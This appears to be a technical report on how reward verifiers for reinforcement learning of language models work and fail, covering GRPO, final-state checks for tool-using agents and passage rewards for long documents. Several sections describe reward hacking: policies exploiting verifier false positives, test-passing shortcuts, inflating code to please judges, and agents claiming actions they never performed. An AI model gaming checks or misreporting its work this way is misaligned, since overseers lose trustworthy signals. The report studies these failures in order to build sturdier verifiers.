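# Verifying rewards when reinforcement learning moves to long documents, images and tool-using agents

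## How verifiable rewards work, and what long inputs, images and tools change

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by automatically checking whether each of its attempts at a task succeeded, then making attempts like the successful ones more likely. The check may compare a number with an answer key, run a program against a set of tests, or search a database for a booking that should be there. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's preferences between answers. Developers first used RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming problems, where attempts are easy to check. They have since applied it to questions about long documents, to images, and to agents that operate software through tools, where deciding whether an attempt succeeded takes much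 more work.

### The training loop

The model being trained is the *policy*, and one complete attempt by it at a task is a *rollout*. The policy generates several rollouts for each task. They differ because the policy picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so on a problem of medium difficulty some rollouts are right and others wrong. A *verifier*, which can be any rule, program or model that turns a rollout into a reward, scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens in rollouts with above-average rewards for their group more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. The adjusted policy then generates the next rollouts. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes the whole process as alternating between rollouts and policy updates.

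The verifier's marks are the policy's only guidance in this loop, since nothing shows it how to solve the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one of the best-known runs, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps. That required more than five million marks, at a rate people could not match. In the basic form of the method, the reward arrives once, at the end, and applies equally to every token of the rollout. A wrong step is therefore rewarded too if the rollout still reaches the right number.

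In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They used it as the last stage of an openly documented recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. They kept the existing objective for learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and zero for any other. The training set held just under 30,000 prompts. Half were school and competition mathematics problems with known answers, and the rest were instructions with a constraint that a short program can check, such as a minimum length. Lambert and colleagues did not claim the idea was wholly new, since others had already trained on answer matching in mathematics alone, and they left more complex verifiers to later work.

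DeepSeek-R1 made the method widely known. DeepSeek-AI trained a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on human-written solutions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and the response followed a required format, and it placed no constraints on the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. By the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison dates the start of the trend to OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024.

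### How GRPO scores a rollout against its group

Lambert and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. A rollout counts as good when it earns more than predicted. The predictor is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the predictor and instead compares each rollout's reward with the average for a group of rollouts on the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* still used a learned reward model; DeepSeek-R1 paired GRPO with rule-based checks.

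For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, GRPO gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the rollout's tokens up, and a negative one pushes it down. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, but the advantage settles the direction of the push.

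Suppose the policy makes 8 rollouts and the verifier gives 1 to two of them and 0 to the other six. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each rollout that passed has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each that failed has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Now suppose the verifier mistakenly accepts one of the six wrong rollouts as well. The mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.484. The accepted wrong rollout's advantage goes from about −0.58 to about +1.29, so training reinforces it instead of discouraging it. The mistake also lowers the advantage of the two correct rollouts from about +1.73 to about +1.29, and that of the five remaining wrong ones from about −0.58 to about −0.77.

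| Group of 8 rollouts | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, verifier right about all 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 correct, verifier also accepts 1 wrong rollout | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 2 correct, verifier rejects 1 of them | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| None correct, verifier accepts 1 wrong rollout | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The worst case is a task that the policy cannot yet do. An accurate verifier would reject all eight rollouts, so their rewards would be equal and the group would contribute nothing to the update. If the verifier wrongly accepts one rollout, the update reinforces a wrong answer with an advantage of +2.65, the largest that eight yes-or-no rewards can produce.

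Part of that size comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation for $k$ passes among $G$ rollouts as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. It shrinks when nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias towards questions that are too easy or too hard. One variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division, and another, DAPO, discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward. Neither variant corrects the sign of the advantage for the wrongly accepted rollout in the worked example. Under Dr. GRPO, that advantage is smaller than with the division but still positive, at +0.625 when it should be −0.25.

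The scale of the reward doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 10 and 0 therefore give the same advantages as rewards of +1 and −1, which *VERLTOOL* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes as the typical form. With yes-or-no rewards, the advantages depend only on which rollouts the verifier accepts and which it rejects.

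Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, showed that when such updates repeat in an idealised model, the policy's probability of success converges to a level above the reference model's. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, note that this analysis holds for any yes-or-no reward. "Success" in it therefore means acceptance by the verifier, and they conclude that GRPO amplifies wrong acceptances along with right ones.

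### Kinds of verifier, and the two ways to be wrong

Answer matching is the simplest kind of verifier. The policy is prompted to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box. A program extracts the answer, standardizes its notation, and compares it with a reference answer as text, as a number within a tolerance, or as an algebraic expression.

Verification by execution works for outputs that a computer can run. A test suite runs the policy's program on a set of inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. The tests replace the answer key, but a program that passes them may still fail on inputs the test writer left out. For formal proofs, a proof assistant such as Lean does the checking.

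A final-state check verifies an agent's work by querying the *final state*, which is the condition of files, databases and applications when the agent stops. For example, it can check that a report exists in the right folder, or that a customer's address has changed and other customers' addresses have not. Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers into answer checkers, execution-based checkers and model-based checkers, without a separate class for final-state checks. This report treats them as a separate class because they examine the agent's effect on its surroundings, while the others mostly examine what the policy wrote.

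A *judge* is a language model, with or without vision, used as a verifier. It reads the rollout, usually with a reference answer or a list of criteria, and returns a verdict. Judges can grade answers that no rule covers, but they are neural networks with weaknesses that a policy can learn to exploit. DeepSeek-AI had seen this problem with learned reward models in large-scale training, so it did not use them for reasoning tasks. It did use them for general requests, where it had no rule to apply, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement-learning stage.

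Any of these can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a wrong rollout that the verifier accepts, such as a sorting program that crashes on an empty list but passes because no test contains one. A *false negative* is a correct rollout that the verifier rejects. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a string comparison that rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong rollouts accepted, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of correct rollouts rejected.

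A false-positive rate that looks tolerable on easy tasks can send much of the reward to wrong rollouts on hard tasks, because more of the rollouts are wrong. If 20 of 100 rollouts are correct and the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates are both 10%, it accepts 18 correct rollouts and 8 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the rollouts it rewards are wrong.

Both definitions depend on what the developer counts as correct. A lucky guess is a correct rollout if the developer only wants the right number. Gupta and Joshi note that if the developer wants valid reasoning, a right answer that rests on flawed steps is a false positive, which a verifier that checks only the answer cannot catch.

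*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way that does not accomplish the intended task. The standard example is a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Every such rollout is a false positive with respect to the intended task, but "reward hacking" refers to how the rollout earned its reward. The policy does not have to intend it. If one rollout in eight happens on a trick that the verifier accepts, the trick gets a positive advantage, later groups contain more of it, and the loop described above reinforces it further. The damage done by a given error rate depends heavily on whether the policy can find and repeat the error.

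### Where the simple picture stops

In a short mathematics problem, the question contains all the evidence, the answer is one number, and the text of the rollout is the whole result. Other tasks may lack any or all of these properties.

The evidence for an answer may lie anywhere in a long input. Suppose a model is asked how much notice a tenant must give under a 200-page commercial lease. A clause near the front sets sixty days, and an amendment near the end changes it to ninety. One rollout finds the amendment and answers ninety. Another never reaches it but answers ninety because many leases have that figure. Answer matching gives both the same reward, although only the first shows *grounding*, which means basing an answer on the supplied document or image instead of on memory or guesswork. If the writer of the answer key stopped at the front clause, the key lists sixty days and every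 correct rollout becomes a false negative. A judge must also find the amendment or receive it from someone who has.

More outputs become acceptable, so exact matching fails. Suppose the input is a bar chart without printed values, and the question is how much sales fell between two years. The true figure is 12.4 million. "About 12 million", "12.5m" and "roughly a tenth" may all be fair readings of the chart, but an exact comparison rejects them all. A tolerance of 10% accepts the first two, but also accepts a rollout that compared the wrong pair of bars and got 13 million by chance. A judge could accept "roughly a tenth" as well, if it can read the chart or has the underlying figures. Loosening the comparison removes false negatives but allows false positives, so someone has to decide how loose it should be.

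When a model uses tools, the result may be a state of its environment that nobody sees unless something records it. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe ordinary language-model training as a one-step decision problem, in which the model receives a prompt and gives a response. An agent acts over many steps and observes only part of its environment, which its tool calls can change but its text does not. The *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of a rollout's outputs, tool calls and observations, therefore contains material from both the policy and the environment. Jiang and colleagues write it as alternating actions and observations, where an observation may be text, an image or video. They exclude the observations from the training objective because the policy did not produce them.

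Long trajectories also make the group comparison harder. Wolfe cites GLM-5.2, whose developers switched from GRPO back to PPO for long tasks. Their software split very long trajectories into pieces, so rollouts of the same task produced different numbers of pieces with very different lengths, and the developers preferred to learn from each rollout separately.

Suppose a customer-service agent is asked to cancel the later of a customer's two orders and refund it, and it reports that it has done both. The agent would send the same message if it had cancelled the earlier order, or both orders, or if the refund call had failed and it had overlooked the error. Only the order and payment records distinguish these cases, and those records are temporary. As Wolfe explains, each rollout needs its own isolated copy of the environment, often in a software container, because eight agents sharing one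 database would interfere with one another's results. The *harness* is the software that runs the agent, passes along its tool calls and starts the verifier. It also creates these copies and later deletes them, so it has to query the records or save a snapshot of them first. Otherwise the verifier has only the trajectory, including the agent's own account of what it did.

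## Stating what counts as success and what evidence would show it

A verifier can check only the evidence that exists when it runs, so before writing one, the developer has to decide what must be true for the task to count as done and what evidence would show it.

One example task combines a long document, an image and a software tool. A company buys parts under a 60-page contract. An agent receives the contract, a scanned invoice for 400 parts, and access to the company's accounting application, which already has a record of the invoice. The agent has to check the record against the two documents and correct it. Page 9 of the contract gives a standard price of €44.50 per part, but a schedule on page 47 lowers it to €42.50 for orders of 250 or more. The invoice charges €46.50, but the print is blurred and the figure looks a lot like €48.50. The existing record has both the contract price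 and the invoiced price wrong.

| Field | Record at the start | Correct record |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed price | €44.50 | €42.50 |
| Charged price | €48.50 | €46.50 |
| Amount in dispute, for 400 parts | €1,600 | €1,600 |

The amount in dispute is right from the start, because the two mistakes cancel out.

### Splitting the task into conditions

"Correct the record" is too vague for a program to check. The developer can split it into five conditions and name the evidence for each:

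1. The agent took the agreed price from the schedule on page 47. The passage it cites and the log of pages it opened bear on this.
2. It read the charged price off the invoice. The evidence is the part of the scan that shows the price.
3. The saved record has the three correct values. The database shows this after the agent stops.
4. Nothing else in the application changed. Showing this takes a comparison of the whole database before and after.
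5. The agent's closing message matches the record.

*VICT* (2026), a method for tracing an agent's reward back to its steps, stores conditions in a similar form. Each condition has a check that a program can run, a note of the evidence the check reads, and a description in words that is only for people to inspect.

It is easy to forget to check that nothing else changed. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, borrows two terms from program specification. The *postcondition* requires the requested change, and the *frame condition* restricts all other changes. In one task from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the agent must request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. Abrich took a correct run and repeated its last request, so one coworker received two requests. The benchmark's tests passed this run because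 they matched requests to people without counting them. Abrich found the same gap in a second group of tasks. Adding a count check for each group rejected all six runs with duplicates and still passed the six correct runs. In the invoice task, tests without a count check would pass an agent that saved the corrected record twice.

Other conditions never appear in the instruction. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), whose *Veritas* system writes verifiers automatically, give the example of a refund, where company policy also requires the agent to get confirmation first and report back afterwards. They supplied a library of such rules for the system to search. But each added condition can make a verifier reject correct work. They also gave the system nine short principles, such as judging outcomes and ignoring details that the task leaves open. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents,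 the system wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts when the principles were removed. The generated verifiers' agreement with the official verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Each figure comes from one run, but repeat runs of two other configurations differed by less than 0.1.

The developer also has to decide what should happen when the agent can't finish, for instance because the scan is illegible. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the agent's process a score and the outcome a separate label. An agent that meets a login wall and reports it clearly still gets the outcome label "failure" because it did not reach the goal, but an agent that asks for missing information in an under-specified task gets "success".

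### What each kind of evidence can miss

| Evidence | In the invoice task | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A message giving both prices | Whether the agent guessed, and whether it saved anything | Very low: a comparison with a key |
| Cited passages | The schedule on page 47 | Whether the agent used the passage, and whether another clause overrides it | Someone must mark the right passages, or a judge must read them |
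| Image region | The unit price on the scan | A misreading of the right region | Someone must mark the region, or a judge with vision must look at it |
| Action sequence | Opening page 47, editing, saving | Whether the actions took effect; a fixed sequence also rejects other valid routes | Low for logging, high if a judge reads long trajectories |
| Final state | The record and the rest of the database | How the agent found the values, and changes outside the data queried | An isolated copy of the application and a check written for each task |
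| Live inspection | Opening the record in the running application | Anything the inspector doesn't try | The application must keep running, and a model must operate it |

A verifier needs a rule for which evidence counts when two kinds disagree. Zhang and colleagues put this rule in an "evidence header", which lists what the verifier will receive when it runs. If comparing the states before and after can settle whether a condition holds, the verifier must use that result even if the trajectory contradicts it, because an agent can easily claim to have done something it hasn't. If no listed evidence can show that a condition holds, the verifier must declare it unchecked.

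To show the difference on a banking task, they took a successful run, deleted the call that recorded the customer's identity check, and left the conversation unchanged. A verifier written without the header accepted the run because the customer's date of birth appeared in the conversation. One written with the header checked for the missing database entry and rejected the run. By the same rule, a verifier should use the accounting database to decide whether the agent corrected the prices, regardless of what the agent says in its message. But the database cannot show which page the agent read, so the verifier has to check that condition against the trajectory, or the developer has to acknowledge that it is unchecked.

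Action sequences are probably more useful for catching forbidden moves than for measuring progress, and *RLVP* (2026) argues that this is true of verifiers in general. For example, an action log would clearly show that an agent had approved a payment nobody asked for, but it would be weak evidence that the agent was halfway to finding the right price.

The computation needed for checking can also limit training. In theorem-proving experiments, *RLVP* found that GPUs sat nearly idle while CPUs checked each proof step. A judge can keep the overhead of live inspection low by using it rarely. During one training run in *VeriCUA* (2026), a trained judge tried to probe the application about 4% of the time, and about 3% of those probes failed to run. Its verdicts matched an executable check in 81.4% of cases.

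### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team (June 2026), proposes three criteria for comparing verifiers. *Scalability* is whether the verifier can produce rewards with few enough resources to be practical for training. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's real intent the reward reflects. *Robustness* is whether the verdicts stay faithful on unusual inputs and as the policy keeps optimizing against them. A check that reads only the three fields of the invoice record is scalable but not very faithful, since it misses damage elsewhere in the database.

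The team claims that most existing approaches satisfy only two of the three criteria of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. It describes unit tests as scalable and relatively robust but shallow, judges as scalable and faithful but exploitable, and human experts as faithful and robust but impossible to scale.

Its own results suggest that this overrates unit tests. The team trained a coding model with tests as the reward and used a monitor to flag shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. Averaged over three benchmarks, 40.2% of rollouts passed the tests without a flag and 28.6% passed with one, so about four in ten passes involved a suspected shortcut. Without further protection, these tests were scalable but neither faithful nor robust. When the team penalised flagged behaviour during training, flagged passes fell to 0.6%. However, the team used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts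 and to measure them, so the figure excludes any that the monitor can't recognise.

Judges' faithfulness is also in doubt. For web-page tasks, the team's judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 head-to-head comparisons. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing individual rollouts, so the low agreement on comparisons matters more than the similar rankings. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge for MCP-Atlas, another agent benchmark, changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when they gave it the same input twice.

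The team's evidence fits its claim about robustness. Policies trained against judges that saw only code and screenshots learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. Training against a judge that operated the page in a browser gave better test results without the growth in length. This judge planned all its clicks in one pass because a step-by-step agent would have used too many resources. The team perhaps comes closest to satisfying all three criteria with this judge, though the evidence for its robustness is a few training curves.

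Verifiers do much better when the task defines success narrowly. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a blinded audit of 100 valid and 100 invalid results found two wrong acceptances and two wrong rejections. The verifiers in *DocOps* (2026), a document-editing benchmark, matched a manual audit on 122 of 128 decisions. They also detected 174 of 180 planted errors, including 34 of 36 that altered something the agent should have preserved.

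These figures support scalability and faithfulness, but planted errors reveal little about what a policy might find over thousands of training steps. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends measuring a verifier's error on rollouts from both the start and the end of training, and searching for inputs that it wrongly accepts. The survey uses only two criteria, availability and credibility, which avoids treating robustness as a fixed property of the verifier when it depends heavily on the policy. "Only two of three" seems best read as a rough warning, since some verifiers meet fewer than two and the robustness of the good ones is mostly unmeasured.

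### A minimum test, and what gets past it

Tencent's Hy Frontier Team (2026), in *UI-Mate*, set a minimum requirement for the verifiers it used to train an agent that operates desktop software. For each task, one program builds the initial state $\mathcal{E}_0$ and an example of the finished work, the reference state $\mathcal{E}^*$. A separate agent writes the verifier $R$ from the task specification, without seeing how the program reached the reference state. The team keeps the task only if

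$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1.$$

The verifier must reject a computer in its starting state and accept one on which the task is complete. This test rules out verifiers that always give the same verdict and tasks that are already complete before the agent starts. It also catches a verifier for the invoice task that checks only the amount in dispute, which is €1,600 both before and after the task. Several other faulty verifiers would still pass this test.

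| What the verifier checks | Initial state | Reference state | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount in dispute is €1,600 | 1 | 1 | The minimum test catches it |
| The record changed, and the amount equals 400 times the price difference | 0 | 1 | Accepts €44.50, €46.50 and €800 |
| The three fields are correct | 0 | 1 | Accepts an agent that also overwrote other invoices |
| The agreed price is the exact text "42.50" | 0 | 1 | Rejects "42.5" |
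| The agreed price is €44.50 and the charged price €46.50 | 0 | 1, if the reference has the same mistake | Rejects every correct record |

The check on the price difference tests only whether the agent's numbers agree with one another. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found the same weakness in 76 of 135 generated verifiers for office workflows, which referred only to values computed during the run. The paper then tied each verifier to known correct values, but about a third of the 17,857 planted errors in one batch still went undetected.

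An audit of τ²-bench by Zhang and colleagues suggests how much the minimum test can miss. For 146 tasks, they ran the official verifier on correct solutions, runs that did nothing, and near-misses, which skipped one step or got one value slightly wrong. On 33 tasks, the verifier rejected runs that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss. These 33 verifiers would pass the minimum test, but on average they rejected only 53% of the near-misses for their task.

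On another 24 tasks, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. The invoice task would have the same problem if the record were already right. The initial and reference states would be identical, so no check on the state alone could return 0 for one and 1 for the other. The verifier would also have to check the agent's message or its actions.

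### How UI-Mate stress-tests and repairs its verifiers

In *UI-Mate*, a language model audited verifiers that had passed the minimum test and flagged about 18% of them as still misaligned with their instructions. Of those, 40% matched too strictly, 23% checked nothing meaningful, and 19% checked the wrong thing. The auditing model will have made mistakes too, so the 18% is an estimate.

The team therefore added further tests. It first splits each verdict into a result for every requirement, to show which check failed. In a *hard-negative probe*, it then changes a successful state into a plausible but wrong one, which the verifier should reject. For the invoice, the wrong state could be a record with the page 9 price, or a correct record alongside a damaged one. In an *alternative-positive probe*, the team completes the task in a different but legitimate way, such as entering the price as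 "42.5", and the verifier should accept the result.

Real rollouts reveal problems that the probes don't anticipate, such as an application that stores a valid result in an unexpected form. The team sends flagged tasks for repair instead of discarding them, which would tend to remove the hard, realistic ones. A repair can change the setup, the reference state, the verifier or, if the goal was ambiguous, the instruction. The task must then pass the minimum test and the probes again. The team reverses any repair that fixes one problem but makes the verifier's decisions harder to inspect or the task less faithful to its specification. It also limits repairs and keeps tasks that remain faulty out of training.

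For its own benchmark of 100 office tasks, the team wrote down the expected score for each altered state before running the verifier. The alterations included wrong values, missing prerequisites and unrequested actions. People also reviewed the tasks and compared the scores with what several agents had done.

A set of test states can also have gaps. *VerifierBench* (2026) looks for them by altering the verifier instead of the finished work. It kept 222 tasks where every alteration changed the verdict on at least one test case. For example, suppose the developer of the invoice verifier deleted the check on the charged price and every verdict stayed the same. That would mean no test state contained a record that was wrong only in that price.

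## Checking answers drawn from long documents

To answer a question about a long document, a policy has to find the relevant passages and then work out the answer from them. As the lease example showed, answer matching rewards a lucky guess as much as a grounded answer. It also gives zero reward both to a rollout that found the right passage but miscopied a figure and to one that never looked for the passage.

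### Why the final answer teaches evidence-finding poorly

Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) analysed this problem mathematically in *LongRLVR*. They cut the document into passages and model the policy as first selecting a set of passages $Z$, then writing an answer. The set of essential passages is $G$. They assume that the expected answer reward is a baseline, for answers that come from guesses or other evidence, plus an amount that depends only on which essential passages the policy selected. Selecting another essential passage never lowers that amount.

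Each passage $j$ has a score $s_j$ inside the policy, and a higher score makes the policy more likely to select it. The probability of selection is $p_j$. Training on answers teaches the policy to find passage $j$ only if raising $s_j$ also raises the expected answer reward. Proposition 1 in the paper limits how strong this effect, the gradient, can be:

$$0 \le \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{ans}}]}{\partial s_j} \le p_j(1-p_j)\,\bar{\delta}_j\,\Pr(\mathcal{E}_j)$$

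Here $\bar{\delta}_j$ is the most that passage $j$ can add to the expected reward, and $\mathcal{E}_j$ is the event that the policy has also selected whatever other passages make $j$ useful. The last factor causes the trouble, because finding one passage can earn nothing without the others. For example, finding the clause that sets a discount earns nothing until the policy also finds the order quantity.

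Suppose a question has four essential passages, the policy selects each independently with probability 0.1, and the answer reward is 1 if it selects all four and 0 otherwise. For any one passage, the probability that the policy also selects the other three is 0.1³, or 0.001, so the gradient for that passage is at most 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.00009. The policy selects all four in one rollout in 10,000, so with groups of eight rollouts, only about one group in 1,250 would contain a success.

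The paper presents the bound as more general than it is. Chen and colleagues allow the selection of one passage to depend on another, but their proof requires the selections to be independent. If a question has two essential passages and the policy always selects them together, with probability 0.1, the bound gives 0.009, but the true gradient is 0.09. For an all-or-nothing reward, the exact gradient is $q(1-p_j)$, where $q$ is the probability of selecting every essential passage in the same rollout and $p_j$ is the probability of selecting passage $j$. Answer-only training therefore fails when the policy rarely selects all the essential passages together. This is likely when the starting policy is weak and the evidence is scattered, but it doesn't happen with every long document.

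In the researchers' own run that rewarded only the answer, the policy's *recall*, the share of essential passages it selected, soon stopped rising, and the answer reward levelled off too.

Answer-only rewards also penalize good search steps. In *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), Alibaba's Tongyi Lab measured how much wording a model's correct and incorrect responses share. The overlap score was 27.7 for short competition mathematics problems and 45.4 for questions about long financial documents. Many wrong rollouts on long documents thus contain mostly right steps, and a negative advantage makes all of those steps less likely. The lab therefore left rollouts with negative advantages out of the update whenever the policy's outputs became too random. A 4B model trained this way averaged 59.4 over six benchmarks, compared with 56.1 for ordinary GRPO.

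### Rewarding the passages

Chen and colleagues instead add a reward for selecting the right passages. In the simplest version, the model earns a fixed amount $\alpha_j$ for each essential passage $j$ it selects. Their Proposition 2 shows that this adds $\alpha_j\,p_j(1-p_j)$ to the gradient, plus further terms that are zero when selections are independent. With a weight of 0.25 for each of the four passages above, the added term is 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225, 250 times the answer-only limit, and it doesn't depend on finding the other three passages.

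A policy could collect this simple reward by selecting every passage in the document. The version they used in training therefore also takes account of *precision*, the share of selected passages that are essential. It combines the two in an F-score:

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The $F$ score uses $\beta = 2$ to give recall more weight than precision, because one missing passage can ruin an answer while an extra one usually does little harm. If the policy selects five passages, including three of the four essential ones, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and $F$ is 0.714.

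The passage reward then blends two parts:

$$r_{\text{ctx}} = \eta F + (1-\eta)\,r_{\text{ans}}F$$

The policy receives the first part regardless of its answer, and the second only if the answer is right. With $\eta$ at 0.1, nine tenths of the passage reward depends on the answer being right. The total reward also includes $r_{\text{ans}}$ as a separate term.

| Selection, with 4 essential passages out of 64 | F | Total reward, wrong answer | Total reward, right answer |
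|---|---|---|---|
| None of the essential ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 essential and 2 others | 0.714 | 0.07 | 1.71 |
| All 4 and nothing else | 1 | 0.10 | 2 |
| All 64 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.25 |

A lucky guess still earns ten times as much as a wrong answer with perfect evidence, so this reward discourages guessing only when the policy can also answer correctly with evidence.

The 0.07 can have a large effect because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but one rollout selected the five passages above while the others found nothing. Under answer-only rewards, the group would contribute nothing. With the passage reward, the better rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned a full point. The passage reward and any errors in the passage labels therefore have the most influence on questions the policy can't yet answer, which is where the reward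 is needed.

### What the passage reward achieved

Chen and colleagues trained on 46,000 questions, each about a different book, scientific paper or code repository of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. They trained three models with the combined reward and compared them with versions trained on the same data using either GRPO with the answer reward alone or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate written answers.

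| Benchmark and model | Untrained | SFT | Answer reward only | Answer and passage reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 31.2 | 32.4 | 36.2 |
| LongBench v2, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 33.0 | 33.2 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| LongBench v2, Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 40.2 | 39.6 | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| RULER-QA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 64.7 | 67.8 | 80.3 |
| RULER-QA, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 65.0 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 78.7 |
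| RULER-QA, Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 75.2 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 88.9 |

LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions about realistic documents, and RULER-QA has synthetic questions that require combining facts. For the 14B model on LongBench v2, the paper's abstract uses a baseline of 39.8, the score after answer-only training, while the introduction uses 40.2, the score of the untrained model. The difference is about two questions, so the choice of baseline hardly affects the gain.

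Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions helped little, which suggests that the gains came from the reward rather than the data. The gains also carried over to inputs longer than any in training. On RULER-QA at 128,000 tokens, the 14B model scored 83.5 with the passage reward and 64.2 without it.

The policy needed both parts of the reward. When the team rewarded the 7B model only for passages, its recall became excellent and its LongBench v2 score rose quickly, but the score later declined. A policy can evidently learn to list the right passages without getting better at using them. Performance peaked at $\eta = 0.1$. It was worse at $\eta = 0$, where the early reward was too sparse, and at $\eta = 1$, where the passage reward no longer depended on the answer. Performance also peaked at $\beta = 2$. Scores stayed high when the team cut the test documents into 16 to 128 passages.

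### Who decides which passages are essential

The passage reward is only as accurate as its labels, and one model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, both wrote and checked them. Chen and colleagues split each training document into 64 passages and grouped them by topic. They showed the model one group at a time and asked it to write questions and answers and to identify the passages essential to answering each question. The same model then rated each result from 1 to 10. The team kept only the highest-rated result for each document, and only if it scored at least 9.

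The model saw only one group of passages when it wrote each question, so it could not label evidence in the rest of the document. If page 3 of a contract summarises the price schedule on page 47, and the model saw only page 47, a rollout that cites the summary gets an $F$ of 0 even though the summary is valid evidence. Asking the model to rate its own question is unlikely to reveal the omission.

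Labels can also include passages that the answer doesn't need. The paper prints one training example, about a novel in which a civilisation disappears. The labels mark four passages as essential, but the printed excerpts of three of them contain every fact in the answer. The fourth, near the start of the book, summarises the decline. A rollout that cited only the other three would lose credit for omitting it and get an $F$ of 0.79.

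These errors can cause training to penalize a correct rollout. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group answer correctly, but seven cite the labelled passages and one cites equally good evidence elsewhere. The seven each receive a reward of 2 and the eighth receives 1, so GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65. With an answer-only reward, all eight would have an advantage of zero.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer correctly from alternative evidence, but they don't measure how often their labels exclude it. They also don't explain how they marked free-form answers in training. Their closest test of the labels varied the quality rating of the training data. The 7B model scored 38.6 on LongBench v2 after training on the best-rated questions, 36.6 with middling ones and 34.8 with the worst. Training on lower-rated data hurt performance, but the rating covers the clarity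 of the question and the correctness of the answer as well as the evidence, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the passage labels.

Benchmark scoring doesn't use these labels, so label errors can't have inflated the gains and more likely reduced them. The larger danger is that the policy learns to cite the passages Qwen3-235B-A22B would cite. Where any of several sets of passages would be enough, a developer could list every set and use the highest $F$, though someone would first have to find them.

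### Rewarding quotations without labels

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, avoid passage labels. They also object to dividing the document into passages, which can split a fact between two of them, and to making the policy list passage numbers, which real users don't ask for. Their policy quotes the document word for word as it reasons. A second model with fixed weights then measures how much easier the quotation is to predict when the model is given the question and document.

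The measure uses the model's average surprise per token, $\mathcal{L}$, which is high when the model gives the actual words a low probability. For a quotation $s$, question $x$ and document $c$, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}(s \mid x, c)}{\mathcal{L}(s)}$$

If a quotation's average surprise is 4 without the document and 0.4 with it, its reward is 0.9. A well-known phrase might go from 1 to 0.8 and earn only 0.2. A rollout's quotation reward is the average over its distinct quotations, or 0 if it has none. A correct answer earns 2 and the required format earns 1.

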